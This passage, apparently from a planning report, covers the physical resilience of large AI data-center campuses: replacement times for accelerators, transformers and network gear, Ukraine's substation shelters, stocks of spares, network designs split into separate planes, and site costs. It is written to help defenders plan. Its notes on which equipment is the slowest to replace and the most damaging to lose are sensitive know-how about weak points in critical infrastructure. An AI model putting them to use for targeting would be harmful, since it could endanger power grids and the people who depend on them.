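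A priority order gives the developer a place near the front of the manufacturer's queue. TrendForce expects Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks to bring in more than $710 billion in 2027. At $5 million to $10 million each, that revenue would represent roughly 70,000 to 140,000 racks. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators contains about 1,400 racks, or one to two percent of the year's production, so Nvidia could replace it with about a week's output if other customers waited.

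Nvidia uses a similar arrangement with its own suppliers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar commitments to six companies, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. An AI developer could likewise pay Nvidia for a guaranteed delivery date, though other large customers would object to having their orders delayed.

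A fast-growing developer that loses a cluster can replace it with the accelerators it has already bought for its next expansion. If it is doubling its capacity every seven months, the deliveries due over that period equal the whole destroyed cluster. It would give up its planned growth, but it would not have to place a new order and wait behind other customers. For most developers with access to Nvidia's products, existing orders and a contract for outside capacity are better protection than a warehouse of spare accelerators.

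### When a country cannot reorder

Export controls can remove both of these options. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits the use of advanced accelerators through data centers in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should close this gap in the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says data centers now need a licence to use such accelerators to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A Chinese developer that lost its halls could therefore neither order replacements freely nor rent them abroad.

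The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A local developer in one of these countries might still get replacements, but its planner should allow time for licensing as well as delivery.

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted accelerators with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite export controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But smugglers cannot promise a delivery date for hundreds of matching racks. At the black-market price, 5,000 accelerators in eight-chip servers would cost about $690 million, compared with $250 million in the United States.

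A developer in this position has more reason to keep a reserve because the wait for replacement accelerators is much more likely to determine its recovery time. If a new hall takes ten months and replacement accelerators take 24, a reserve of 5,000 accelerators provides 5% of the old capacity for the 14 months when the new hall would otherwise be empty. For an American developer that could get new racks within six months, the same reserve would not speed up recovery from the loss of a hall.

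Idle accelerators also take up a larger share of this developer's computing capacity, since it has fewer accelerators. Its best reserve would be accelerators in use at other domestic data centers, with a plan to recall them. Domestically made accelerators could take over some inference. According to 鉅亨網's *#GB300 新聞*, the Chinese developer MiniMax has adapted its M4 model to Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Moving a training run to them would be harder because engineers would have to rewrite and test much of the code.

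The developer would also need more spares for everyday failures. IBM found that many hardware failures required repair by the manufacturer, which may refuse to service restricted equipment. If servers failed at Meta's rate and a tenth of the failures were beyond local repair, the developer would lose about 6% of its servers each year without any attack. It would need enough spares for the cluster's whole working life. After a fire, it should try to clean and reuse every rack it can, as Yandex did when it moved its three supercomputers.

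## Protecting and replacing transformers and other power equipment

New accelerators are useless until the site has electricity. American buyers wait almost two and a half years on average for a power transformer, about five times the longest wait quoted for a new GB300 rack. Even a very large site has few transformers, and they usually stand outdoors so they can shed heat. An attack that destroyed only the transformers could stop the cluster for longer than a fire in a data hall would.

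### How long replacements take

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average American delivery times for the second quarter of 2025.

| Equipment | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to grid voltage | 143 weeks (33 months) |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks (29 months) |
| Three-phase distribution transformers, the kind that stand beside a hall | 46 weeks (11 months) |
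| Switchgear | 44 weeks (10 months) |

The wait for these distribution transformers grew by 16 weeks in one quarter. They come in standard sizes, but data centers, factories and car-charging stations all need them. A developer that lost a hall along with its distribution transformers and switchgear might wait as long to replace the electrical equipment as to rebuild the hall.

Estimates from 2026 of the wait for a power transformer vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts it above 12 months for most units and above 24 for the largest. The head of Hitachi Energy, the biggest manufacturer, cited waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). PwC analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) gave a figure of up to four years for high-capacity units. The last two figures are worst cases, so they are compatible with an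 average of 128 weeks. For standard medium-voltage switchgear, Power Peak Digest gives 24 to 32 weeks.

In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, the broker Patrick Tarver disputes the shortage altogether. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the engineering drawings, and he blames the long waits on utilities that buy only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver sells transformers for a living, and his estimate leaves out the design work. Still, a developer that is free to choose its suppliers should get quotes from smaller ones before planning around a 29-month wait.

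Supply is growing slowly because manufacturers must train engineers to design each unit and can wait two to four years for a new factory's machines, according to pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026). Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 units in 2025 to about 1,100 in 2030. New American restrictions on Chinese power equipment could slow this improvement. Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, estimates that they could disrupt trade that has been worth more than $22 billion since 2025.

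A government could move an attacked site to the front of the queue, but the manufacturer would still have to design and build the transformer. Repair may be quicker if the damage is limited. Fragments often break the bushings, the insulated conductors that carry current through the wall of the tank. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings too, so a developer should store a few sets. They cost far less than a transformer, and without them a transformer with an intact core could be out of service for as long as one that was destroyed.

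### What on-site generation changes

An on-site gas plant makes the developer less dependent on the grid, but it may not remove the need for large transformers. Generators that produce electricity at 11 to 33 kilovolts can feed the site's own distribution network directly. A plant that also exchanges power with the grid needs step-up transformers, which have the longest wait in the table.

Large gas turbines are at least as hard to replace as transformers. Industry estimates in 2025 commonly put the wait for the biggest models at three years or more. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A developer that relied on a few such turbines would still face a long wait to replace one. Many small engines would be safer because losing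 several would reduce capacity only slightly, and the owner could rent replacements on trailers. The engines might still all depend on one gas pipeline, since a site can store little gas.

On-site generation helps most when the grid connection can also carry much of the load. If each can supply 60% of what the site needs, the developer pays for 20% more capacity than it uses but keeps 60% of its power if an attack destroys either one. This works only if the two sources do not share a switchyard.

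### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Ukraine has tested the physical protection of transformers more thoroughly than any other country. Russia began large-scale strikes on its grid in October 2022, and in 2023 the government defined three levels of protection for high-voltage substations. Business Censor's *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025) describes them:

- Level I consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stone or sand) that stop fragments.
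- Level II is a reinforced-concrete structure around a transformer, strong enough to withstand attack drones.
- Level III is a much larger permanent structure that should withstand a direct hit by a single missile.

A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so the planners applied selective hardening nationwide and reserved Levels II and III for the large transformers that are hardest to replace.

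The grid operator, Ukrenergo, and the state Restoration Agency both built the shelters, at very different prices. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias (nearly $3 million) per transformer for Level II shelters. The Ukrainian outlet Nashi Hroshi found prices of 200 million to 500 million hryvnias (roughly $5 million to $12 million) at the agency. A parliamentary commission concluded that Ukrenergo had paid about the market price and the agency three to four times as much.

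Level III proved too expensive. The agency signed 22 contracts worth an average of about 4.5 billion hryvnias each, or more than $100 million. Foreign partners did not want to pay for so many structures before anyone had tested the design, and work stopped at most sites in 2024. By October 2025 none of the structures was complete. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Kyiv energy research centre, said in Komersant's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that Level III cost three or even four times as much as the equipment inside. He thought the money would be better spent on spares.

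Ukrenergo has put one substation in an underground bunker and started on a second, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. It can't afford to bury all of its nearly 100 key substations.

### What survived

Official accounts of Level II protection are very favourable. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal said that some shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. In October 2026 he told parliament that 235 transformers had Level II protection and that a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in six months, according to h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026). He has also said that crews repair protected sites within a week instead of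 months.

Independent evidence supports the claim about drones. The parliamentary commission, which otherwise criticised the programme, knew of only one case up to October 2025 in which a missile broke through a finished Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. Several transformers were lost at sites with unfinished shelters. Kharchenko visited a protected substation that was still operating the morning after six drones attacked it.

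The claims about missiles are weaker. Experts interviewed for Focus magazine's *Иллюзия защиты* (2026) say Level II does not protect against ballistic missiles, which it was never designed to do. The single hit in six months is also weak evidence of the shelters' strength, because Russia may be choosing other targets. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, says in Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that Russia now aims at transformers protected only by gabions and no longer tries to break the concrete. If he is right, each shelter protects its own transformer partly by diverting attacks to less protected ones, as in Bier's model.

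Russian attacks have continued to damage unprotected equipment. From September to the end of October 2026, Russia carried out more than 350 attacks that damaged over 800 pieces of Ukrainian energy equipment (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). About 350 pieces were lost, h.ua reports, so crews could presumably repair more than half. But Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*, describes repeat strikes that damage equipment before crews can finish repairing it.

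Counts of how many transformers have shelters also differ. Nahorniak says a third of Ukrenergo's do, while the company's head said half in late 2025. Its former head, Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, said more than 70 of its 160 to 180 large transformers had them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025). Shmyhal's 235 is more than Kudrytskyi's total for Ukrenergo, so it probably includes other companies' equipment.

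Kudrytskyi thought that the sheltered transformers could carry all or nearly all of Ukraine's consumption, since the full set could carry two to three times what the country used. Yet Ukraine still had long power cuts in November 2026. Some cities can run short even when national capacity is sufficient, because a surviving transformer in one city may be of no use to another. An AI site's transformers are all close to its halls, but few developers would buy two or three times as many as they need, so sheltering 40% of them would protect only about 40% of the site's power supply.

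A sheltered transformer also depends on equipment outside the shelter. Nahorniak calls the relay protection, which detects faults and trips the breakers, the brains of a substation. Ukrenergo has built underground rooms for it at three of its 84 substations, and he says these have worked well. At an AI site, the control building and switchgear would need similar protection.

Delays left many transformers exposed. By November 2026, builders had finished none of the 26 shelters planned in the Kyiv region, according to Focus magazine's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026). Anti-corruption investigators also released recordings in which people discussed raising the kickback on shelters for nuclear plants from 10% to 15%. Even without corruption, the owner has to switch off the equipment while crews build around it, as Ukrainian News reports. An AI developer can avoid this shutdown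 by building the shelters before the site opens. The shelters must let heat escape, since a fully loaded 100 MVA transformer gives off several hundred kilowatts.

### The 2012 recovery transformer trial

Ukrenergo also keeps two to three times the normal reserve of high-voltage equipment. How quickly a spare can enter service depends on its weight, its design and the state of the site. In March 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security and three partners tested a transformer designed for fast replacement. T&D World's *Ready to Roll* (2013), by a manager at the Houston utility that hosted the trial, gives the timings:

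- Monday, 8:05 a.m.: In St. Louis, crews took three partly assembled transformers out of storage, drained their oil and loaded them onto trailers.
- Tuesday: The parts and oil reached Houston, 900 miles away, followed by the transformers in the late afternoon.
- Wednesday to Friday: A team of 35 technicians assembled the units, filled them with oil and connected the lines. Most worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours.
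- Saturday, 6:15 p.m.: The transformers began to carry load, after a damaged connector had held up the work for nearly four hours.

The whole job took 5 days, 10 hours and 10 minutes. Conventional methods take two months or more, according to the DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)*.

Much of the time saved came from using three smaller transformers, one for each of the grid's three phases, instead of one large one. Each had a capacity of 200 MVA and weighed about 57 tonnes for transport. A permit to move such a load takes hours, while one for a heavier unit can take weeks because states must first check that the roads and bridges can carry it.

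The trial was easier than recovery from an attack would be. Two of the transformers went onto an existing foundation, and the breakers and switches around them worked. After an attack, crews might first have to clear burned oil and wreckage, pour new concrete and replace the switchgear. Six days is therefore close to the best possible result, and a planner might allow two months for a well-prepared spare.

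### Making sure a spare fits

A spare transformer must match the voltages on both sides of the one it replaces. The 2012 units converted 345 kilovolts to 138, which suits a utility's substation. An AI site usually needs 11 to 33 kilovolts on the lower side, so the same design could restore the grid outside the site but could not supply the data halls.

Smaller differences, such as those in impedance, also matter. Impedance measures how strongly a transformer resists the flow of alternating current, and when transformers run in parallel, those with lower impedance carry more of the current. The Houston units had twice the impedance of their neighbours, so they never carried more than half their rated load during the first year. Any more would have overloaded the others.

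Old grids contain many different transformer designs, but a developer building a new campus can order every power transformer to one specification, so any spare fits every position. Campuses that connect to the grid at the same voltage can also share spares. However, a design fault would affect every transformer built to that specification.

A transformer keeps its value in storage much better than an accelerator, since it can work for decades and its design changes slowly. The main danger is moisture, which soaks into the paper insulation around the windings, weakens it and makes it age faster. The owner fills the tank with dry oil, or with dry gas at slightly above outside pressure, and checks it for leaks because seals harden with age. Bushings need their own dry storage. Drying a damp unit may add weeks to the recovery, so regular oil tests and an occasional trial energising are worthwhile.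 The warehouse must also be on a road that can carry the transformer.

### Shared reserves

American utilities already share spare transformers through the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), which began in 2006. Each member keeps an agreed number of transformers and must sell them to another member that needs them, but only if terrorists disable a substation and the president declares an emergency. It might be disputed whether a strike by a foreign state qualifies. Only electricity companies can join, so an AI developer would benefit mainly through its electricity supplier.

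Grid Assurance, a company founded by several large utilities, works more like insurance. Subscribers pay a fee, the company stores transformers and other equipment in secure warehouses, and a subscriber can buy what it needs after an attack, a severe storm or another qualifying event. This covers more situations than STEP, but the stock has to match the utilities' equipment and may not include an unusual transformer used at an AI site.

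Congress asked the Department of Energy in 2015 to plan a national transformer reserve. In its 2017 report, the department preferred to rely on the industry's own programmes. In 2024, government advisers proposed a "virtual" reserve, in which the government would promise to buy transformers that manufacturers could not otherwise sell. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* calls for a strategic reserve of grid components and priority access to transformers for the most important data centers.

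A national reserve of transformers would help after an attack on many sites at once, which could exhaust any one company's spares. But filling it now would be difficult because American transformer supply fell about 30% short of demand in 2025, according to POWER, and every transformer added to the reserve would lengthen another buyer's wait. An AI developer that cannot tolerate a long outage should buy its own spares and treat the shared programmes as extra protection.

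### Shielding, spares or a second supply route

Suppose a site has 14 transformers of 100 MVA each. Level II shelters would cost about $3 million each at Ukrenergo's price, though American builders might charge more. Wood Mackenzie prices a 20 MVA transformer made in the United States at $1.28 million to $1.41 million, depending on tariffs. A 100 MVA spare would cost about $7 million at the upper price per MVA. This estimate is probably high, because larger units usually cost less per MVA.

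The table shows what a buyer would get at these prices if an attack destroyed every exposed transformer but left the halls and switchgear intact. It assumes that crews can install the spares within two months and that the site has no extra capacity.

| Plan | Cost | Power at once | Power after two months | Power after two months if every shelter fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 shelters | $21 million | 50% | 50% | None |
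| 14 shelters | $42 million | 100% | 100% | None |
| 7 spares | $49 million | None | 50% | 50% |
| 7 shelters and 7 spares | $70 million | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 14 spares | $98 million | None | 100% | 100% |

Fourteen shelters are the best value if the attacker has only drones. If the attacker has missiles that can break through the concrete, the shelters may save nothing, while spares in a distant warehouse would still be safe. Spares also help after an ordinary breakdown. Seven shelters and seven spares are a reasonable compromise when the developer does not know what it will face.

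These sums are small next to the cost of the site. Even 14 spares would cost about 0.3% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, and less than a third as much as a reserve of 5,000 accelerators. One fourteenth of Abilene's roughly 400,000 accelerators would rent for about $43 million a week at the short-term price quoted earlier, so preventing a one-week outage of one transformer could pay for all 14 shelters. Spares are harder to get than to pay for, because they have the same 29-month wait as any other order. A growing developer can order transformers for its next campus early and store them until it needs them.

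A second supply route costs more and takes longer. A high-voltage line over easy terrain costs very roughly $3 million a mile, so ten miles would cost about $30 million. A second substation able to carry the full load would need another 14 transformers, bringing the total to about $128 million before switchgear and land. The developer could instead divide its original 14 transformers between two substations on opposite sides of the site, each with its own line. It would then keep half its power if it lost either substation.

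Two grid power routes keep part of the site running without any repair, which neither exposed transformers nor stored spares can do. But the lines must come from different parts of the grid, or the site will share the weakness of the Yandex data center whose two lines started at one substation. The local grid must also have hundreds of megawatts to spare at the second connection. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development* identifies permits as the main cause of delay for transmission projects, especially in advanced economies. A second route is therefore an option for a new campus, but seldom for one whose operator already fears an attack.

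### When restored power is of no use

If an attack destroys both the halls and the transformers, and builders need ten months for new halls, a developer without spare transformers would then wait another 19 months for power. A developer with spares could have power after two months, but would have no halls to connect for the next eight.

The operator should not hurry to install the spare transformers if the data halls are not ready, because the spares are much safer from another strike in the warehouse than on their foundations. Crews could first clear the substation and repair its foundations, then bring in the spares about two months before the halls are ready.

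Damage to the cooling system can also limit a hall that looks undamaged. Pumps and outdoor cooling units stand close to the electrical equipment, so the same fragments can puncture pipes and break fans. Without coolant, racks of more than 100 kilowatts overheat within minutes and shut down. If half the cooling is lost, restoring more than about half the power doesn't help until crews repair the cooling.

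The surviving power equipment and the surviving halls may also be at opposite ends of the site. Switchgear that lets any transformer feed any hall solves this if the designers include it from the start and route the connecting cables away from areas likely to be damaged. If no hall will be ready for a long time, the developer may do better to send its spare transformers to another campus that uses the same voltages and where a shortage is delaying new halls.

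## Protecting the core network

A site with power, halls and accelerators still can't train a large model until its network works. In the invented example, replacement core switches arrived after five months, sooner than any other equipment, so they never delayed the recovery. Five months may be too optimistic now that some optical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. A network is harder to wall off than a transformer because it runs through every hall.

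### How the accelerators are joined

The fastest links are inside the rack. In a 72-accelerator Nvidia rack, they give each accelerator 1.8 terabytes per second, about nine times the capacity of a typical connection to the rest of the cluster, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). If a rack survives an attack, its internal links probably do too.

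Cables run from each rack to first-layer switches, which are usually nearby. Core switches connect the first-layer switches to one another, mostly over fibre. In the usual arrangement, a fat tree, the upper layer has as much total capacity as the lower one, so any two accelerators can communicate at full speed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a two-layer network of this general kind at the company's Fairwater sites.

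Storage often has its own network. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes Google's newest design, which has one network within each group of accelerators, another between groups, and a third that leads to storage and other sites. If the third network failed, the accelerators could still exchange results but could not load a checkpoint, so a recovery plan has to cover it too.

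### Whether the core has a centre

The core network that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters doesn't need its own bunker. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, explain how it splits each accelerator's 800-gigabit connection into four or eight slower ones. Each leads to a separate network, called a plane, that reaches every accelerator.

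The split also lets each switch serve more connections. With eight planes, two layers of switches can connect 131,072 accelerators, while a conventional design with the same switches reaches about 65,000 with three layers. For the same capacity, the eight-plane design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as the conventional one.

At full size, each plane would have 512 first-layer switches near the racks and 256 core switches. The whole cluster would have 4,096 first-layer switches, two thirds of its total, and 2,048 core switches. Losing one core switch would remove about 0.05% of the core's capacity. During a run on 75,000 accelerators, core switches needed rebooting four times. In the case Araujo and colleagues show, training slowed briefly when the switch stopped passing data, and the reboot itself had no effect.

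Google's Virgo network also has parallel planes, each with its own control system, and can connect 134,000 accelerators. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, 2026) calls such designs increasingly common and proposes a version with no core layer, in which switches connect directly to one another.

A builder can still put every plane's core switches in the same room, and might do so to keep cables short, because long cables add delay and cost. Microsoft stacks its halls in two storeys for the same reason. A planner therefore has to find out which planes share a room, a power supply or a cable route.

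### Losing some of the planes

If a core network with 16 equal planes loses four, it keeps 75% of its bandwidth. Training slows by less than a quarter because the accelerators spend much of each step calculating. They also send much of their data while they calculate, which adds no time unless the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

Suppose that in each 12-second training step, the accelerators calculate for nine seconds and wait for the network for three. If bandwidth falls to 75% of its original level, the wait grows to 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 seconds and the step to 13, so training runs at 12/13, or about 92%, of its original speed.

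| Planes left | Bandwidth | Length of a step | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 12 seconds | 100% |
| 12 | 75% | 13 seconds | 92% |
| 8 | 50% | 15 seconds | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 21 seconds | 57% |
| 0 | None | The run stops | None |

The lower rows are optimistic, since some transfers that used to finish during the calculation would start to outlast it.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a network with four planes. When a server lost its link to one plane, its traffic recovered to 75% of full speed within three milliseconds. In a training run on 64 servers, a similar failure lengthened each step by less than 5%. Because all the servers wait for the slowest, this gives some idea of the effect of losing a whole plane, though the cluster was small.

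A badly damaged plane can slow a cluster more than one that has failed completely. In the system that Araujo and colleagues describe, each accelerator's network card divides its data equally among the planes it can reach. Suppose four of 16 planes each lose three quarters of their core switches. The core still has 13/16, or 81%, of its capacity, but the equal split limits every plane to the speed of the damaged ones, so the cluster can use only 25%. Switching off the four damaged planes would raise this to 75%. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the problem but have not seen it in production. Nvidia's system reduces it by sending less data through congested planes.

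If one building holds all 16 planes, a single fire can disable the entire core. The cluster of 131,072 accelerators would then break into 512 groups of 256, each still connected by its first-layer switches and large enough for inference. With four planes in each of four buildings, the same fire would leave 75% of the core's bandwidth, as long as the cables and power for the other planes did not pass through the burned building.

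### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data and turns the packet back into light. An optical circuit switch uses small mirrors to steer the light from one fibre to another, and the path stays fixed until the operator moves the mirrors. SemiAnalysis compares the optical switch to a railway switch.

Google's TPU v4, described in a 2023 paper, was the first supercomputer to use optical switches. Its 48 switches joined 64 racks of 64 chips. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, describe Ironwood, a 2025 system with 9,216 chips in 144 blocks of 64. Running four large jobs of 32 blocks each leaves 16 blocks spare. If a block fails, the mirrors in the switches connect a spare in its place, wherever the spare is in the system. Google's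 earlier machines had fixed wiring, so a job needed idle chips that were all next to one another.

Optical switches would also help with rebuilding. Nobody could use a TPU v3 system until crews had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. With optical switches, an operator can use each block as soon as its own chips and cables are ready. The operator could also join surviving blocks from different parts of a damaged site.

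Optical switches cannot route around the loss of the room that holds them. Every TPU v4 rack had cables to all 48 switches, so a fire in that room would have affected the whole machine. But a developer could easily store spares for so few devices. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on networks built from cheap optical switches, lists a 64-port model at $30,000, and *Opus* (2026) cites a commercial one with up to 300 ports on each side. Even if the larger models cost $150,000 each, 48 of them would cost about $7 million. The spares would also become obsolete slowly, because their mirrors can reflect the faster signals of the next generation of chips.

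### Links between sites

Some training runs already span more than one site. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in several data centers, and that the run made useful progress 93% of the time. Microsoft has built a dedicated optical network between its AI sites and laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre in a year. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, the most time-sensitive exchanges stay within a site, while the long-distance network carries cross-site training traffic and copies of checkpoints.

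If two sites training a two-trillion-parameter model exchanged 4 TB of gradients in ten seconds, the links between them would need to carry 3.2 terabits per second in each direction. Losing half that capacity would lengthen the exchange to 20 seconds. Losing all of it would not necessarily end the run, because in the method Google used, each group of accelerators keeps a complete copy of the model. One site could continue training alone, more slowly, while the other did different work.

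The network operator RETN finds that customers who once accepted two long-distance lines now expect four or more, according to CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026). Extra lines protect a site only if they do not share a duct or cable route. One explosion or careless excavator driver can cut all four lines in a shared duct. Separate companies may rent fibre in the same duct, so the planner needs route maps as well as contracts. The contracts should forbid the companies from later moving a line onto a shared route.

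RETN puts the price of a line on a separate route at about €1,800 a month, compared with €600 for an ordinary one. An AI cluster would need much larger and more expensive lines, but even at three times the ordinary price, lines on separate routes would cost little compared with an idle site. Time is a bigger obstacle, because coordination with network operators for remote sites now starts two to five years before opening, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). A developer should therefore plan separate routes along with the site's power and buildings.

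### What the core costs and how long replacements take

The core accounts for only a small part of a cluster's price. For illustration, if a switch costs $60,000, the 2,048 core switches in the eight-plane design would cost about $123 million. The links between the two layers would need about 262,000 optical modules, which convert between electrical signals and light. At an assumed $1,000 each, these would add $262 million. The total, excluding fibre and labour, is $385 million, or about 4% of the $9.1 billion that the racks would cost at $5 million each.

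Delivery times for network equipment have grown sharply. RETN reports that optical networking equipment used to arrive in about three months but now takes 12 to 15, and sometimes 18 or more. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* describes deliveries of long-distance optical equipment stretching into 2028. The fibre company Lightpath cites waits of up to 60 weeks for fibre cable and notes that construction projects compete for the same crews and permits. *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) reports significantly longer waits for switches and tight supplies of memory and circuit boards, so a planner should ask the manufacturer for a delivery date.

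Optical modules may be the hardest part to buy quickly. Antipov (2026), in *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до 2029 года*, reports that buyers have already booked data-center optics until 2029. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that a proposed American ban on new Chinese modules could leave accelerators idle for lack of connections. If modules took 14 months to arrive and halls took ten months to build, a stockpile of modules would shorten recovery by four months. A large developer might instead divert modules it had ordered for its next campus.

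Crews then have to connect everything. Khashab and colleagues say the network is perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to start quickly, because it has hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables. Even construction dust can make a connector fail, and soot would presumably be worse. Still, the Colossus cluster reached full capacity in four months. A cluster can also start before every cable works. In one Nvidia test, removing 10% of the links cut bandwidth by only 11%.

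### A hardened room, separate planes or stored spares

A hardened room for all 2,048 core switches would need about 4 MW of power and matching cooling if each switch used two kilowatts. About 131,000 cables would have to enter through its walls, and they would still be exposed outside the room. The room would also save time only if the halls survived, because the switches would otherwise have no racks to connect.

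The table compares the options after a fire in one core room, with the halls and the cables to any other core rooms undamaged.

| Arrangement | Bandwidth at once | Bandwidth after crews install the spares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All planes in one hardened room | 100% if the protection holds, otherwise none | No spares | Exposed cables, power and cooling |
| Planes in four ordinary rooms | 75% | No spares | Shared software or cable routes |
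| All planes in one ordinary room, spares for a quarter of the core | None | 25% | A long interruption |
| Planes in four ordinary rooms, spares for a quarter of the core | 75% | 100% | Longer cables and storage costs |

The last arrangement is the best choice for most new sites. Spares for a quarter of the core would cost about $96 million at the assumed prices, and with the planes separated, those spares can replace everything a single fire destroys. Separation adds little delay. An extra 300 metres of fibre adds about 1.5 microseconds to the roughly 6.5 microseconds a message took to cross the core in tests by Araujo and colleagues. At an existing site with all its planes in one room, moving some of them would interrupt training, so a developer might start with spares.

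Separate rooms do not protect against a fault that all the planes share. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 switches in which software bugs caused 17% of failures. A bad update could stop every plane at once if the operator installed it everywhere on the same day. Updating one plane at a time would avoid this.

### Spares and saved settings

A spare switch can be useless if it has the wrong port speed or can't run the cluster's software. Modules must also match the cluster's fibre type, wavelength and way of splitting connections, so parts stored for a four-plane cluster might not suit an eight-plane one. Microsoft's switch software runs on equipment from several manufacturers, which gives the company more choice of replacements. Developers should connect a few of their spares to the live network each year, and replace their stock when they change the cluster's design.

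A new switch also needs a backup copy of its settings. At one megabyte per switch, settings for all 6,144 switches in the eight-plane design would take up about six gigabytes. In the OpenAI and Microsoft design, engineers set each switch's forwarding table at installation and almost never change it. Networks that recalculate their routes automatically also need a backup of the software that does so. With optical circuit switches, the copy should record which fibres the mirrors connect.

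The developer should keep these copies offline and away from the site, together with switch software, licences, passwords and a map of every cable. Without the map, crews might have to trace thousands of fibres by hand. An intruder could use these files to study the network, so the developer should encrypt them and store the key where it would survive the attack.

Losing the management systems can lock engineers out of working equipment. In October 2021, a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another. Service took about six hours to return, partly because the failure had also disabled the tools engineers normally used to fix outages. At an AI site, the servers that check passwords and control the switches might be in the hall that burned. A second set in another building, with its own network connection and a way to log in without the main system, would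 let crews start work on the surviving network planes.

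## Selective hardening compared with hardening or dispersing the halls

Spare transformers and separate switch rooms cost little compared with a cluster, but a developer also needs to know how they compare with a bunker or several smaller sites. The estimates below assume a hypothetical campus with 1,000 MW of IT power, which would draw about 1,200 MW in total. Scaled in proportion to Abilene, it would have about 485,000 accelerators in 6,700 racks. Fourteen 100 MVA power transformers would supply it.

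### What the site costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The table splits the $26 billion using proportions from the broker Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and the $12 billion using percentages from *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a weaker source.

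| Item | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $18.0 billion | 47% |
| Network | $6.0 billion | 16% |
| Other processors and storage | $2.0 billion | 5% |
| Power equipment | $5.1 billion | 13% |
| Cooling | $2.4 billion | 6% |
| Building shell and land | $2.3 billion | 6% |
| Interior fitting and other systems | $2.2 billion | 6% |

The split of costs within the facility is uncertain. Bernstein estimates that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of its own $35 billion total, or more than $11 billion for power and cooling, compared with $7.5 billion in the table.

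Estimates of the total also vary. S&P Global (2026) puts it at $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, while Foxconn's chairman puts it at $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Epoch AI's figure falls to about $30 billion if the gigawatt includes cooling and electrical losses. Budgets can also be far too low. The price of one Michigan campus more than doubled to $16 billion (Tolomia, 2026, *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*).

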